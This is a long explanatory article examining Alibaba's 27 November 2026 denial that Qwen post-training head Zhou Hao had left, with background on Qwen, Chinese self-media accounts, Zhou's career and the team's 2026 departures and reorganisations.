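# Alibaba's denial that Qwen post-training chief Zhou Hao had left, and its threat to sue

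## What are Qwen, post-training and a self-media account?

On 27 November 2026 a Chinese online account named Top Huaren Kechuang She (Top华人科创社) published an article saying that Zhou Hao, head of post-training for Qwen, Alibaba's family of large language models, had left the company. The Qwen team denied it the same day. The team called the article a fabrication, said the account had got Zhou's name wrong, and announced that it would sue, as the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *千问Qwen后训练负责人周浩离职？* (2026).

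### Alibaba and Qwen

Alibaba is a technology company based in Hangzhou, in eastern China, best known for its online shopping sites. It also runs a large cloud-computing business, which rents computing power and software to other companies. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT set off a race among Chinese technology companies, Alibaba introduced its own large language model, Tongyi Qianwen (Lucia, 2026, *Apple’s China AI partner has had a rough ride*). A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, using patterns in an enormous amount of existing text. Qwen is the international name for Qianwen (千问, roughly "a thousand questions"), and people use it for both the models and the team that builds them.

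Soon after the launch, Alibaba began publishing the weights of its models. Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what a model produces. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, change it and build products on it. Alibaba had released more than 460 Qwen models this way by August 2026, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Other Qwen models stay on Alibaba's own servers, and customers pay to use them through Alibaba Cloud. The free models help sell the paid service because developers who already know Qwen are easier to win as cloud customers. Alibaba offers the models to businesses through its cloud in China, Southeast Asia and Africa.

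Qwen struggled at first, even inside Alibaba. Some of the company's teams kept using Llama, Meta's open model family, well into 2024. Fliggy, Alibaba's travel service, later tried R1, a model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. According to Lucia, this changed in late 2024, when the Qwen2.5 models began to win over developers in China and the United States, as well as more of Alibaba's own teams. Qwen3 followed in April 2025 with eight open models that could work through hard problems at length or answer simple ones immediately.

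Alibaba released Qwen4-Max, its newest flagship at the time of the dispute, on 16 November 2026, eleven days before the article about Zhou appeared. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters (weights), handles images as well as text, and can take in about a million tokens (fragments of text) at a time, as 东方财富网 noted in *阿里千问辟谣Qwen后训练负责人离职* (2026).

Alibaba built Qwen in its research unit, Tongyi Lab, until the reorganisations of 2026. Token Foundry, a division that Alibaba formed in June 2026, now develops the models.

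### How widely people use it

The best public measure comes from Hugging Face, an American company whose website is the main library for open AI models. It counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models in the first seven months of 2026, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). That is nearly ten million Qwen downloads a day, but it doesn't mean ten million people, because a company's software may download the same model every time it starts, and each download can add to the total.

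Alibaba gives a larger number, more than 3 billion downloads. Rai wrote that these came within six months, while China Daily presented the figure as a running total across all platforms, including ModelScope, a Chinese model library that Alibaba set up. Hugging Face's count is safer to use because it covers a known period and does not come from the company being measured.

Downloads also leave open what developers do with the files. A better sign of real use is the number of derivatives, meaning models that someone has made by altering a Qwen model: a version with extra training on legal documents, say, or a compressed one that fits on a laptop. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer report as counting 151,448 of these on its site, with 180 to 210 new ones arriving per day. Google's models had 82,506. Hugging Face followed with an autumn report on 30 November, Reynolds (2026),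 *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, and the Qwen total had by then passed 170,000, by the account in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). That is about what the summer's daily rate would produce, so the growth seems to have been steady. (Alibaba speaks of more than 300,000 derivatives, again a higher figure than Hugging Face's.)

According to the same report, Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model that Alibaba released in August 2026, collected more than 13,000 likes in its first month, faster than any earlier model on the site. That popularity doesn't mean it is the strongest model, though. On one ranking that Hugging Face cites, the leading open models took two to five months to match the scores of the best closed ones. Much of Qwen's appeal comes from its price and what developers are allowed to do with it.

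Many iPhone owners in China are about to get Qwen on their phones. China restricts foreign AI technology, so Apple had to work with Alibaba and the search company Baidu to offer Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to Chinese customers, as ChinaTechNews.com (2026) explains in *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*. Apple had previously released these features only outside China. Regulators gave Apple an initial clearance in July 2026. By mid-October the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had also granted the permits Apple needed to add Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, Alibaba's model for making images and video, to its phones.

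At the end of October, Apple confirmed that Qwen would run inside Siri, its voice assistant, in China, according to Constantin (2026) in *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen*. In a test version released to developers on 4 November, Siri can pass some requests to Qwen, and users can ask about a photo, a PDF or a set of slides. Qwen also drafts text on request in Apple's Writing Tools, as 凤凰网 described in *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026). Apple left out Siri AI, the more advanced assistant it had presented in June.

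As of 2 December, the public release was due later that month, according to MacDailyNews in *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026). The article about Zhou therefore appeared between the test version and the launch, when more people than usual had a reason to care whether the Qwen team was working well.

### Pre-training and post-training

Developers train a model like Qwen in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they run a vast amount of text through the model, and software adjusts its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment. The model absorbs a great deal of language and fact this way, but it only continues the text in front of it. If someone asks it for a short, polite note to a landlord about a broken boiler, it may carry on with another request, perhaps for a note to the neighbours about noise, because web pages often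 list such requests together. After the second stage, post-training, the model writes the note to the landlord. Much of post-training uses examples of good answers and the model's own attempts, which people or software have scored. TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026) defines post-training as the stage that refines how a model follows instructions, reasons and behaves in practical use.

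Much of what users notice about a model comes from this second stage. It affects whether answers keep to the requested length, whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and how well it carries out tasks with many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. That is why the post-training chief's job is considered senior. But the person who holds it works on future models, so a departure from Alibaba would not change a model that developers have already downloaded, such as Qwen3.8-27B.

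Developers outside Alibaba can also post-train Qwen models. Many of the derivatives on Hugging Face are published Qwen models that someone trained further for a particular language or trade. These developers depend on Alibaba for the model they start from, and on its next release if they want a better one.

### Self-media accounts

In its statement, the Qwen team called the publisher a 自媒体 (*zimeiti*), literally "self-media"; TechNode, writing in English, used "online publisher". The Chinese term covers anyone outside the licensed news organisations who publishes on their own channel on an internet platform, such as an engineer who writes in the evenings, a former journalist with two employees, or a company with many accounts. Long articles mostly appear on WeChat, the messaging app that nearly everyone in China uses, where a person or business can open a public account and send articles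 to subscribers. Weibo, Toutiao and Zhihu are also common, and many authors post the same text on several platforms at once.

As a business, a self-media account is much like a Substack newsletter or a YouTube channel, but its legal position is very different because the Chinese state licenses news. To publish its own reporting on public affairs online, an organisation needs a permit from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Only established press organisations and bodies under official supervision can get one, and their reporters carry state press cards. Commercial websites can apply for a narrower permit to republish what the licensed press has written. The typical self-media account has neither permit. It can still write about companies, products and careers, since the permit system is aimed mainly at politics and other public affairs. Talk about who works where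 in the technology industry is somewhere near the edge of what the system covers.

One report of Qwen's denial took the licensed route. 东方财富网, a financial website, carried a piece from Southern Metropolis Daily, a newspaper in Guangzhou, with the newspaper's name above the text, so anyone with a complaint knew which newsroom had written it. A self-media account may have an editor who asks for a second source, or it may be one person with a phone, and readers often cannot tell which. Some of these accounts belong to experienced reporters and publish accurate stories before anyone else does. A licence determines who may publish news and under whose supervision, but a licensed newspaper can still get a story wrong.

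These accounts make money mainly by attracting readers. The platform places advertisements in or below an article and shares the income with the author. Companies also pay for sponsored articles, and an account with a large following can charge more for them. Some authors take tips from readers or sell courses, industry reports and membership of private chat groups. An article written in an hour can earn as much from advertising as one that took a week, if both draw the same number of readers. Authors therefore have a reason to publish first, and calling someone to check a story takes time. Newspapers face the same pressure, but they usually have other staff whose job is to resist it.

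News about who has joined or left a technology company suits self-media accounts well. It is short, needs no technical knowledge, and interests recruiters, investors, competitors and the company's own employees. It is also hard to check from outside. Companies seldom announce the departure of a researcher below the top rank, so for a while the only people who know for certain may be the researcher, a few colleagues and the personnel department. Word gets out through a screenshot of an internal message or a remark in a chat group. One account publishes it and others rewrite the article, often without adding a source, so five versions of a story may come from a single claim.

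Accurate news about Qwen's staff has come out informally before. When Junyang Lin, the team's technical leader, left in March 2026, the public learned of it from Lin's one-line farewell. Alibaba did not publicly explain why Lin left, Lucia writes, but the business publication 36Kr reported tensions inside the team over a planned reorganisation, hiring and computing resources. Readers who had followed that episode knew that an official announcement might come late or not at all, so they had some reason to take an unofficial report seriously.

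凤凰网 said the claim that Zhou Hao had left drew attention because the stability of the post-training team directly affects how good the models become. The Qwen team said the article was part of a series of false claims about its members that had kept appearing recently ("近期"), and that it would take legal action against those responsible.

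## What was claimed and what was denied on 27 November 2026?

### The article

The article was titled 《Qwen 后训练负责人周浩离职》, or "Qwen post-training head Zhou Hao leaves". The title had no question mark or character such as 传 ("rumoured"), which Chinese writers often add when they are unsure of a departure. 凤凰网 added a question mark when it repeated the title in its own headline. The verb 离职 (*lizhi*) means to leave a job. It usually means quitting an employer altogether, which is how TechNode understood it, but it can also mean giving up a particular post.

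As of 6 December 2026, the article's text could not be found online, and none of the outlets that covered the dispute quoted a sentence from it or described its evidence. The author may have cited a colleague of Zhou's, shown a screenshot, named a new employer, or offered no evidence at all. This is a serious gap because some kinds of evidence are easy to check. If the article named a new employer, for instance, a reporter could have called that company.

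The account may have deleted the text, or the platform may have removed it after a complaint. It may also still be up. The press reports don't identify the platform or who runs the account, and if the platform is WeChat, ordinary search engines reach only part of what people publish there. The account's name means roughly "Top Chinese Tech Innovation Club", and its word for Chinese, 华人, covers people of Chinese descent anywhere in the world. Zhou, who worked at Meta and Google DeepMind before Alibaba, would be an obvious subject for it.

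The hour the article was published is also uncertain. The earliest timestamped report of the denial is *阿里千问澄清后训练负责人周浩离职传闻，将起诉造谣自媒体* (2026), which the technology news site IT之家 (ITHome) published at 13:41 Beijing time. The report dates the article to the same day, so the article appeared between midnight and 13:41, and Qwen responded in less than fourteen hours, perhaps much less.

### Qwen's statement

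Qwen's response was about four sentences long. Two outlets printed it nearly word for word, and their versions differ only at the start. 东方财富网, using the text from Southern Metropolis Daily, put the statement in quotation marks and began with the claim about Zhou, identifying the accused only as a "self-media" publisher. 凤凰网's version begins with Qwen naming the account and the article. This version is probably closer to the original, because IT之家 and other outlets also report that Qwen named the account in its response.

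Qwen's main claim is that the article is 纯属造谣, "pure rumour-making", by an account that made up facts (杜撰事实). This contains two accusations. The first is that the story is untrue and Zhou had not left. Alibaba is in a good position to know whether Zhou had left, since it knows whom it employs. The second is that the account invented the story. Alibaba knows much less about this, because an author who trusted a bad tip could have published the same article without inventing anything.

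Some newsrooms used a milder word in their headlines, 不实 ("untrue"). They include National Business Daily, in 叶 (2026), *千问辟谣：周昊离职不实！*, and the business news group Yicai, in 陈 (2026), *千问辟谣：周昊离职不实*. IT之家 added the charge that the article lacked basic fact-checking. This charge does not appear in the wording that 凤凰网 and 东方财富网 printed, so it looks like IT之家's own comment. The portal Sina republished IT之家's report with a summary marked as AI-generated, which lists the comment straight after Qwen's accusations, so readers could easily attribute it to Qwen.

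Qwen denied that Zhou Hao had left, but it did not say that he still runs post-training. Most readers will have understood the denial that way, and they were probably meant to. But the denial would also be true if Zhou had resigned and was working out his notice, or if he was about to move to another job inside Alibaba. Nothing in the coverage suggests either, but Qwen could have ruled out both with one more sentence.

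On the lawsuit, Qwen wrote only that it would sue (我们将起诉) to hold the account legally responsible. It named no court, filing date or sum, and did not say whether it wanted damages, an apology or a correction. It is also unclear who would sue. Qwen is the name of a team and its models, so an Alibaba company would presumably bring the case, though Zhou might have a claim as well. An announcement like this is easy to make and commits the company to no particular step, but it immediately gave other accounts that were thinking of rewriting the story a reason not to.

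The statement's last sentence, about the recent run of false claims, extends the threat to the "relevant parties" (相关主体). Qwen gave no examples and named nobody. The phrase could cover accounts that copied the November article, the publishers of earlier stories, or people who had given them information.

Alibaba had denied other personnel stories that year. In June it rejected a rumour that Zhou Jingren (周靖人), the group's newly appointed chief scientist and a different person from Zhou Hao, was about to leave, and said it had found people organising the rumour's spread online, according to DoNews' *阿里巴巴回应"周靖人离职* (2026). In September it denied that an executive known as Wuzhao (无招) was returning to work on Qwen's office product, according to a headline among the related stories beneath 叶's report. Neither is a very good example of what Qwen described in November, because the June rumour was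 more than five months old by then and the September one concerned an office product. Qwen may have had other stories in mind, but without a list outsiders cannot tell how many there were or whether they were false.

Neither the statement nor any of the reports includes a comment from Zhou. When Junyang Lin left in March, the news came from Lin personally. A short public message from Zhou would have been stronger evidence than a statement from Alibaba, which has an interest in appearing stable. But Zhou's silence is weak evidence of anything, since many companies expect employees to leave such matters to the press office.

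### The wrong character in the name

Qwen supported its accusation of fabrication only by pointing to the mistake in the name. The article has 周浩, but Qwen says the correct form is 周昊. The surname is the same, and the given names are different characters that are both pronounced *hào*, with a falling tone. 昊 refers to the vast sky, while 浩 means vast and originally described a great expanse of water. Both are ordinary characters in Chinese given names, and both full names are written Zhou Hao in English.

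Qwen is very likely right about the spelling, since a team knows its own colleague's name. But the mistake is weaker evidence than it seems that the account had little contact with Zhou, because homophones are among the most common errors in written Chinese. Most people type by sound, entering "zhouhao" and choosing from the names the software offers, so a writer who has only heard a name, or has seen it only in Latin letters, has to guess the characters.

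Many people had seen the name only in Latin letters. In March 2026, Caixin Global (2026) mentioned "Zhou Hao from DeepMind" among the new leaders at Tongyi Lab, without giving the Chinese characters. A Chinese writer working from a report like that could have picked either set of characters.

It is unclear which character the Chinese press used for Zhou's given name between March and October 2026. If Chinese outlets had regularly printed 昊, the writer could have found the right form quickly, and the mistake would show that they did not check. If some had printed 浩, the writer may have checked and copied someone else's mistake.

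The error does not show in either case that the author invented the story. Someone inventing a departure would still have to find out who holds the job, probably by searching the web, and would then likely get the name right if the press had. A person who heard from an acquaintance at Alibaba that Zhou Hao was leaving would know only how the name sounds. A spoken tip, true or false, therefore explains the mistake at least as well as invention does. The author also got the surname, the sound of the given name and the job right, so the name and post were not chosen at random.

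The error makes it less likely that the account had a document, such as an internal announcement or a screenshot of a staff directory. The author would probably have copied the correct character from it, though a hurried writer might still have typed the wrong one. The mistake also suggests that nobody checked the article against a reliable written source before publishing it. That is a fair criticism of the account, but a less serious one than Qwen made.

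The wrong form of Zhou's name spread to professional newsrooms the same afternoon. IT之家 used 周浩 in its headline without marking it as a mistake, although its text explained the correction. 陈's report for Yicai says the article it was covering had miswritten the name as 周浩, but gives the right character only in the headline. These outlets were repeating the article's error rather than making their own. Still, anyone who searched for Zhou that evening would have found both forms on well-known news sites.

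### What the press checked

At least eight Chinese outlets carried the denial within two hours of IT之家's report. National Business Daily published it at 13:56, 凤凰网 at 13:59 and 东方财富网 at 14:03. The technology site TMTPost published 钛媒体's *千问辟谣：后训练负责人周昊离职不实* at 14:30, and Yicai carried the denial at 14:34. The portal China.com published 中华网's *阿里千问辟谣：周昊离职不实，将起诉涉事自媒体 严打谣言维护权益* (2026) at 14:52, using text from the technology outlet Bianews. At 15:41 a financial site reposted 黄 (2026), *千问辟谣：后训练负责人周昊离职不实*, from STAR Market Daily, a newspaper that covers Shanghai's technology stocks. TechNode published an English version at 21:48.

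All of this coverage is based on Qwen's statement. None of the outlets reported speaking to Zhou, to another member of the team or to the account. Three of the reports name a journalist, but they add no facts to what Qwen had said. Much of the text is also the same. 叶 and 黄 introduced the denial in identical words, and 黄's item matches 钛媒体's almost from beginning to end, including the headline. Either the newsrooms copied one another or they worked from a common text, perhaps one that Alibaba sent to reporters.

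TechNode's English report was a step further from the company's statement, because it credited MyDrivers, a Chinese technology site. It still attributed the claims more carefully than some other outlets did, writing throughout that Qwen "denied" or "said" something.

Many of the Chinese headlines use the verb 辟谣 (*piyao*), "to refute a rumour", which is the standard word in Chinese news for this kind of response. It has no exact English equivalent. It presupposes that the company is right, whereas "deny" leaves that open, as does the neutral Chinese verb 否认, which the headline writers could have used. 中华网 went further and wrote in its own voice of an infringing act of fabricating facts (捏造事实的侵权行为), as though a court had already ruled.

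凤凰网 added one sentence of background describing Zhou as a core member of the Qwen team, citing unspecified "technology industry information". The outlet did not present this as a check on whether Zhou was still at work that day.

The wide coverage of the denial is therefore good evidence that Qwen issued it, and of roughly what it contained. But Alibaba is the only source on whether Zhou had left, however many outlets repeated its denial. An outlet that doubted the denial could have asked Alibaba whether Zhou still held the post, or asked Zhou directly. Newsrooms write short items like these in minutes and rarely do either.

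IT之家 ended the Sina version of its report by promising to keep following the matter. As of 6 December 2026, nine days after the denial, there was no public report that Alibaba had filed a suit, or that Top Huaren Kechuang She had apologised, issued a retraction or replied. Nine days is a short time for a lawsuit, and a company can file one without announcing it. The account may also have said something to its subscribers that no news outlet reported.

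## Who is Zhou Hao, and what was the job?

Zhou Hao is an AI researcher who moved to Alibaba from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, in January 2026. Much of what the public knows about his career comes from a LinkedIn profile that two Chinese publications, LatePost and 36Kr, described in March. Google's papers back up part of the profile.

### Education and early career

Zhou earned his first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China and a doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, according to Cheng in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, an English adaptation of 36Kr's report. LatePost dated the doctorate to 2019, as translated in Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead*.

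Neither account gives the subject of the doctorate, but the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of mathematicians and their supervisors, has a likely match in its entry *Hao Zhou*. This Hao Zhou completed a PhD under Grace Wahba at Wisconsin–Madison in 2019, with a statistics thesis on kernel methods, which find patterns in data by measuring how similar each example is to the others. The name, university and year all fit, and machine learning would be a natural next step for a statistician with that training. But the entry doesn't mention Meta, Google or Alibaba, and Madison is big enough to have had two doctoral students called Hao Zhou.

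In Latin letters, "Hao Zhou" can stand for 周昊, 周浩, 周皓, 周豪 and several other Chinese names, and many people who publish on machine learning have one of them. A search for papers by Hao Zhou therefore mixes the work of many researchers, and a paper is weak evidence about the Zhou at Alibaba unless something else, such as an employer or a university, links it to that person.

After Wisconsin, Zhou spent three years at Meta and about four at Google DeepMind, according to Cheng's account of the LinkedIn profile. This fits the dates, since seven years of work after a 2019 doctorate lead to early 2026. But Google created Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging two laboratories, so the four years must include some time at Google or the older DeepMind before the merger. The accounts of the profile don't describe what Zhou did at Meta.

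### What Zhou did at Google

*Gemini* (Anil, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023), the technical report on Gemini 1.0, the first of Google's Gemini models, is the best evidence about Zhou's work. It lists Hao Zhou as "Co-Lead, Gemini App Factuality". The Gemini app is Google's chatbot, and factuality work is meant to make its answers true. Much of this work is post-training. Developers may, for example, train a model to stick to a document the user supplies, or to answer "I don't know" instead of making something up.

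The job carried responsibility but was fairly specific. Fabian Güra and Xinying Song had the same title, and two other leads had factuality among their wider duties. The list of leads for the app has more than forty names. Anil and colleagues listed the leads for the Gemini models separately, including those for fine-tuning, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and Zhou is not among them. Saying only that Zhou "co-led Gemini" is therefore misleading.

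*Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) also lists a Hao Zhou, this time among more than 3,000 contributors and without a role. This is probably the same person, since Zhou was working at Google then, but the listing shows little else about him.

The profile makes larger claims about Zhou's later work. According to LatePost's account of it, as translated by Geopolitechs, Zhou was a key contributor to Gemini 3.0, AI Mode and Deep Research, and led the work on multi-step reinforcement learning for Gemini 3.0. AI Mode is the part of Google's search engine that writes an answer to a question, and Deep Research is a tool that searches the web many times and then writes a report. Cheng says more modestly that Zhou "contributed to" Gemini 3.0 and "worked on" multi-step reinforcement learning. Both accounts come from the same profile, so neither confirms the other. People describe their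 own work generously on LinkedIn, and only a colleague or a Google document could establish how much of this Zhou led.

Zhou's work on multi-step reinforcement learning is probably a large part of why Alibaba wanted him. Suppose someone asks a model which of three laptops has the longest battery life. The model has to search, open a page, notice that the figures are for last year's version, search again and write an answer. During training, it attempts many tasks like this. Software scores the results and adjusts the model's weights to make the sequences of actions that ended well more likely. The score often comes only at the end, so it is difficult to tell whether the second search helped or the model succeeded in spite of it. Cheng mentions tool use and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, as parts of Zhou's work in this area. Developers need these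 skills to build agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little help.

Reports also differ on Zhou's rank. Geopolitechs gives it as "Senior Staff Researcher", while *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three* (Zhang, 2026) gives it as "senior researcher". At Google, "senior staff" is two grades above "senior". The longer title is more likely to be right, since a journalist or translator could easily have dropped a word but would have had less reason to add one.

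### The move to Alibaba

A Qwen insider told 36Kr that Zhou Hao briefly joined Quark, Alibaba's search and AI assistant app, in January 2026 before transferring to Tongyi Lab, where he reported directly to Zhou Jingren. Zhou Jingren ran the lab and was also chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. TechNode gave the same sequence in November but credited it to "earlier reports", so the detail about Quark seems to come only from that insider.

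The reporting line matters because Tongyi Lab was planning to split Qwen by function. Until then, Qwen had its own teams for pre-training, post-training and computing infrastructure, all under its technical lead, Junyang Lin. Under the plan, the lab would combine these teams with others that did similar work, such as those behind its image and speech models. The head of post-training, previously a manager under Lin, could then run a larger unit alongside him.

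Zhou's arrival was therefore sensitive even before anyone had settled what his job was. Tongyi Lab held an emergency meeting on 4 March, hours after Lin announced his resignation. Cheng writes that Qwen members, represented by Liu Dayiheng, who led the team's reinforcement learning, questioned Alibaba's senior managers there about the restructuring, future resources and Zhou. Reinforcement learning is a central part of post-training, so Liu already ran some of the work that Zhou was expected to take on.

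An insider quoted in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) described Zhou's position differently. Alibaba sometimes assigns several teams to the same important project to see which does best, a practice that Chinese technology companies call a horse race. According to this insider, Lin had been competing with Steven Hoi, a former professor in Singapore who had also joined another part of Alibaba before moving to Tongyi Lab, and Zhou could be next to enter the race. On that view, Zhou was a rival to the Qwen team's leaders as well as the new head of one of its departments. This is one anonymous person's interpretation, given two days after a bitter episode.

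### Who ran post-training after March?

Yu Bowen, the previous head of post-training, left at about the same time as Lin. On 4 March LatePost reported that Zhou would take over Yu's role, as did Zhang for Yicai. KrASIA's *Alibaba hires DeepMind researcher for Qwen*, dated 5 March, cited unnamed sources who said Alibaba had recruited Zhou to lead post-training research in Yu's place.

These reports are less independent than they look. Zhang's article follows LatePost's closely, including the remark that Lin, Yu and a third departing colleague had all joined Alibaba as fresh graduates. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026), published on 10 March, also says that Zhou took over Yu's responsibilities. However, the digest dates Lin's resignation to March 2024 in one place and March 2025 in another, so it is poor evidence for anything that depends on timing.

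36Kr was more careful, reporting on 4 March that Zhou's formal role and reporting structure were still under discussion. It was responding to a rumour that Zhou would replace Lin and take charge of the whole team. The same article names Zhou as the person expected to take over post-training, and says many employees believed he would. So both LatePost and 36Kr expected Zhou to get the job, but 36Kr added that Alibaba had not yet made it formal.

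A harder conflict emerged in September, in press accounts of that period. DoNews, citing LatePost, wrote that after Lin left in March, Liu was in charge of pre-training and was also temporarily running the post-training and coding teams. The verb is 代管 (*daiguan*), which means to look after something on someone else's behalf. LatePost is thus the source of both the report that Zhou would take over post-training and the report that Liu was running it.

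The two can both be true if Zhou was the intended successor and Liu kept the team going until he took over. That is the simplest explanation, and it fits 36Kr's remark that the role was still under discussion. Zhou had been at Alibaba for about two months and in Tongyi Lab for less, while Liu had been there since 2021 and knew the team. Alternatively, the managers may have changed their plans after the meeting on 4 March, where the staff made their unhappiness plain. No published account describes what they decided.

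It is also unclear how long Liu's temporary role lasted. 凤凰网's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026), a 23 September article by the technology outlet 字母榜, describes Liu as responsible for pre-training, post-training and coding in the period after Lin. It doesn't use the word "temporarily" or give a date when anyone else took over. Read literally, it suggests that Liu may have overseen post-training for much of the six months. But a summary like this could easily have omitted a handover in April or May, or Liu could have had overall responsibility while Zhou ran the team day to day.

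Alibaba does not appear to have announced Zhou's appointment. The closest thing to a confirmation is the November denial. The title of the November article called Zhou the head of Qwen post-training, and Qwen corrected the name but not the job. Its statement was meant to show that the account had got everything wrong, so if Zhou had never held the post, Qwen could have pointed to that much bigger error than one wrong character in the name. Zhou therefore very likely became head of post-training between March and November. 凤凰网's summary of its report says that the head of Qwen post-training is in fact 周昊, but that is the outlet's paraphrase, and the statement it reproduces only corrects the name.

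Liu may have handed post-training over to Zhou completely after becoming head of Qwen in September, since one person can hardly run the whole project and several of its teams for long, but this is only a guess. If it is right, Zhou had held the full job for about two months when the November article appeared. If Zhou instead took over soon after Yu left, it was closer to nine months.

### Zhou's manager and work at Qwen

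Zhou Hao probably reported to Zhou Jingren through the spring. In an internal email of 5 March reported by China Daily, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, wrote that Zhou Jingren would continue to lead Tongyi Lab. In April Alibaba turned the lab's model work into a full business division, and on 8 June it merged that division with another unit to form Token Foundry, under Wu's direct control. DoNews reported that Zhou Jingren would become the group's chief scientist and set up a new institute for long-term AI research. A later DoNews column noted that the whole model team went to Token Foundry, which left Zhou Jingren without the people he had managed.

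Zhou Hao therefore almost certainly got a new manager in June, assuming he moved with the model team. None of the reports on the merger names that manager. It may have been Wu, who ran the division, or someone between them, since chief executives of companies as large as Alibaba seldom supervise a single training team. From late September, Zhou's manager was most likely Liu, because the head of the Qwen LLM project at Token Foundry would normally oversee post-training. If so, Zhou ended up working for the person who had spoken for the team when it questioned Zhou's arrival. But DoNews' report on Liu's appointment doesn't mention Zhou, and Alibaba has not published an organisation chart showing who managed him.

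Zhou's work for Qwen is even harder to trace. The reports on his hiring and on the November dispute mention no Qwen paper, talk or model that he led. By contrast, DoNews credits Liu with more than 50 papers and lists him as an author of the technical reports on Qwen, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and several related models. Those models all came out before Zhou joined, so their author lists can't show what Zhou did at Qwen.

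Alibaba presented Qwen3.5 on the eve of the Lunar New Year in February, a few weeks after Zhou arrived, so he had little time to affect it. He could have done much more for Qwen3.8-Max, which, according to 凤凰网, ranked first on an index of agent skills from the testing company Artificial Analysis but only seventh on its general intelligence index. Zhou reportedly specialised in agent skills at Google, but the ranking doesn't show how much he contributed, because Liu specialised in reinforcement learning too and was at least nominally in charge of post-training for part of that time, and a training run on this scale involves many people.

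## Why could readers believe that Zhou had left?

Readers who had followed the changes in Alibaba's AI teams would not have been surprised by another departure. Zhou's predecessor as head of post-training had left in March, within days of Qwen's technical leader. Alibaba then reorganised its AI teams three times in twelve weeks and appointed a new head of its language models in September.

### Who left in January and March

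Hui Binyuan, who led Qwen's coding models, was the first to leave, moving to Meta in January. Junyang Lin took over the coding work while continuing to lead the whole project. Lin was still posting job advertisements for the coding team in late February, according to Geopolitechs' translation of a LatePost report.

Lin handed in his resignation on the afternoon of 3 March. At 00:11 on 4 March, Beijing time, he wrote on X, "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." By 4 a.m. the post had more than 5,000 likes.

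Yu Bowen, then head of post-training, left in the same week. Caixin's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) dates Yu's resignation to 4 March, as LatePost does, while Zhang gives 2 March. Li Kaixin, who had worked on Qwen3.5 and on the vision and coding models, also resigned, according to passages from 36Kr that the software developer and blogger Simon Willison translated in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (2026). 36Kr added that many young researchers had resigned on the same day, but did not name them or give a number. Alibaba denied a mass resignation.

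Lin's status stayed unclear for much of that week. 36Kr reported on 4 March that he had not settled the details with Alibaba and might still stay. That afternoon he told colleagues to carry on as planned, without saying whether he would return. Alibaba confirmed the departure in a letter to staff on 5 March, according to Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026). A timeline attached to Caixin's *The Alibaba Engineer Behind Qwen Who Walked Away* (2026) gives 7 March as Lin's last day. However, software wrote that timeline, and the accompanying digest gets the year of the resignation wrong. If the date is right, Lin was still an Alibaba employee for about four days after resigning. A denial in those days that he had "left the company" would have been literally true but very misleading.

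### The staff meeting of 4 March

Tongyi Lab called its staff together at about one in the afternoon, some thirteen hours after Lin's post. The public account of the meeting comes from 36Kr. Geopolitechs and Cheng both translated that account, so their agreement does not confirm it. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, answered questions with Zhou Jingren and Jiang Fang, the head of personnel.

Some of the employees' sharpest questions were about computing power and hiring. Training a large model takes many specialised chips, and Alibaba Cloud rents out the same kind of capacity. They asked why outside customers, including start-ups building their own large models, could buy it easily while the Qwen team did not have enough and could not hire freely. Zhou Jingren said that resources had long been tight and that the difference between internal and outside customers had several historical causes.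 He mentioned a broader plan but did not describe it.

Asked about the restructuring, management said that Alibaba was expanding Qwen, not cutting it back, and that the expansion would need more resources. It also said the change had nothing to do with internal politics. Jiang admitted that the company had explained the restructuring badly.

Employees also raised Zhou Hao's arrival. In 36Kr's account, the closest thing to an answer was Jiang's general remark that bringing in new people inevitably changes how a team is arranged. The account includes no statement from management about what Zhou would run, and the team, which had just lost its leader, still did not know what his job was. Many readers who recognised Zhou's name in November had probably first seen it in coverage of this episode, which presented him as a newcomer whose arrival the existing team had questioned.

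### Who gained and lost control of the models?

Zhou Jingren at first seemed to have kept his position through the crisis. The letter of 5 March kept him in charge of Tongyi Lab. It also put him on a task force with Wu and Wu Zeming, the group's chief technology officer, to find resources across the company for the models.

On 16 March Alibaba created a business group called Alibaba Token Hub. It combined Tongyi Lab, Qwen, Wukong, AI Innovation and the business that sells access to models, according to Reuters' *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026). (The Qwen unit is behind the consumer app. The people who train the models were in Tongyi Lab.) Wu ran the group himself, giving him direct authority over the researchers, the sales operation and the apps. Zhou Jingren still headed the lab, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Efforts Into New Token Hub Unit*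 (2026), but it was now one of five units under Wu.

Sun (2026), a commentator at TMTPost, saw this as the end of the Qwen team's independence. Sun wrote that under Lin, the team was like a separate "armory" that often followed its own technical preferences in what it supplied to Alibaba's products. That fits LatePost's description of a team that had started building its own image models, speech models and computing infrastructure, although other Alibaba teams already did such work.

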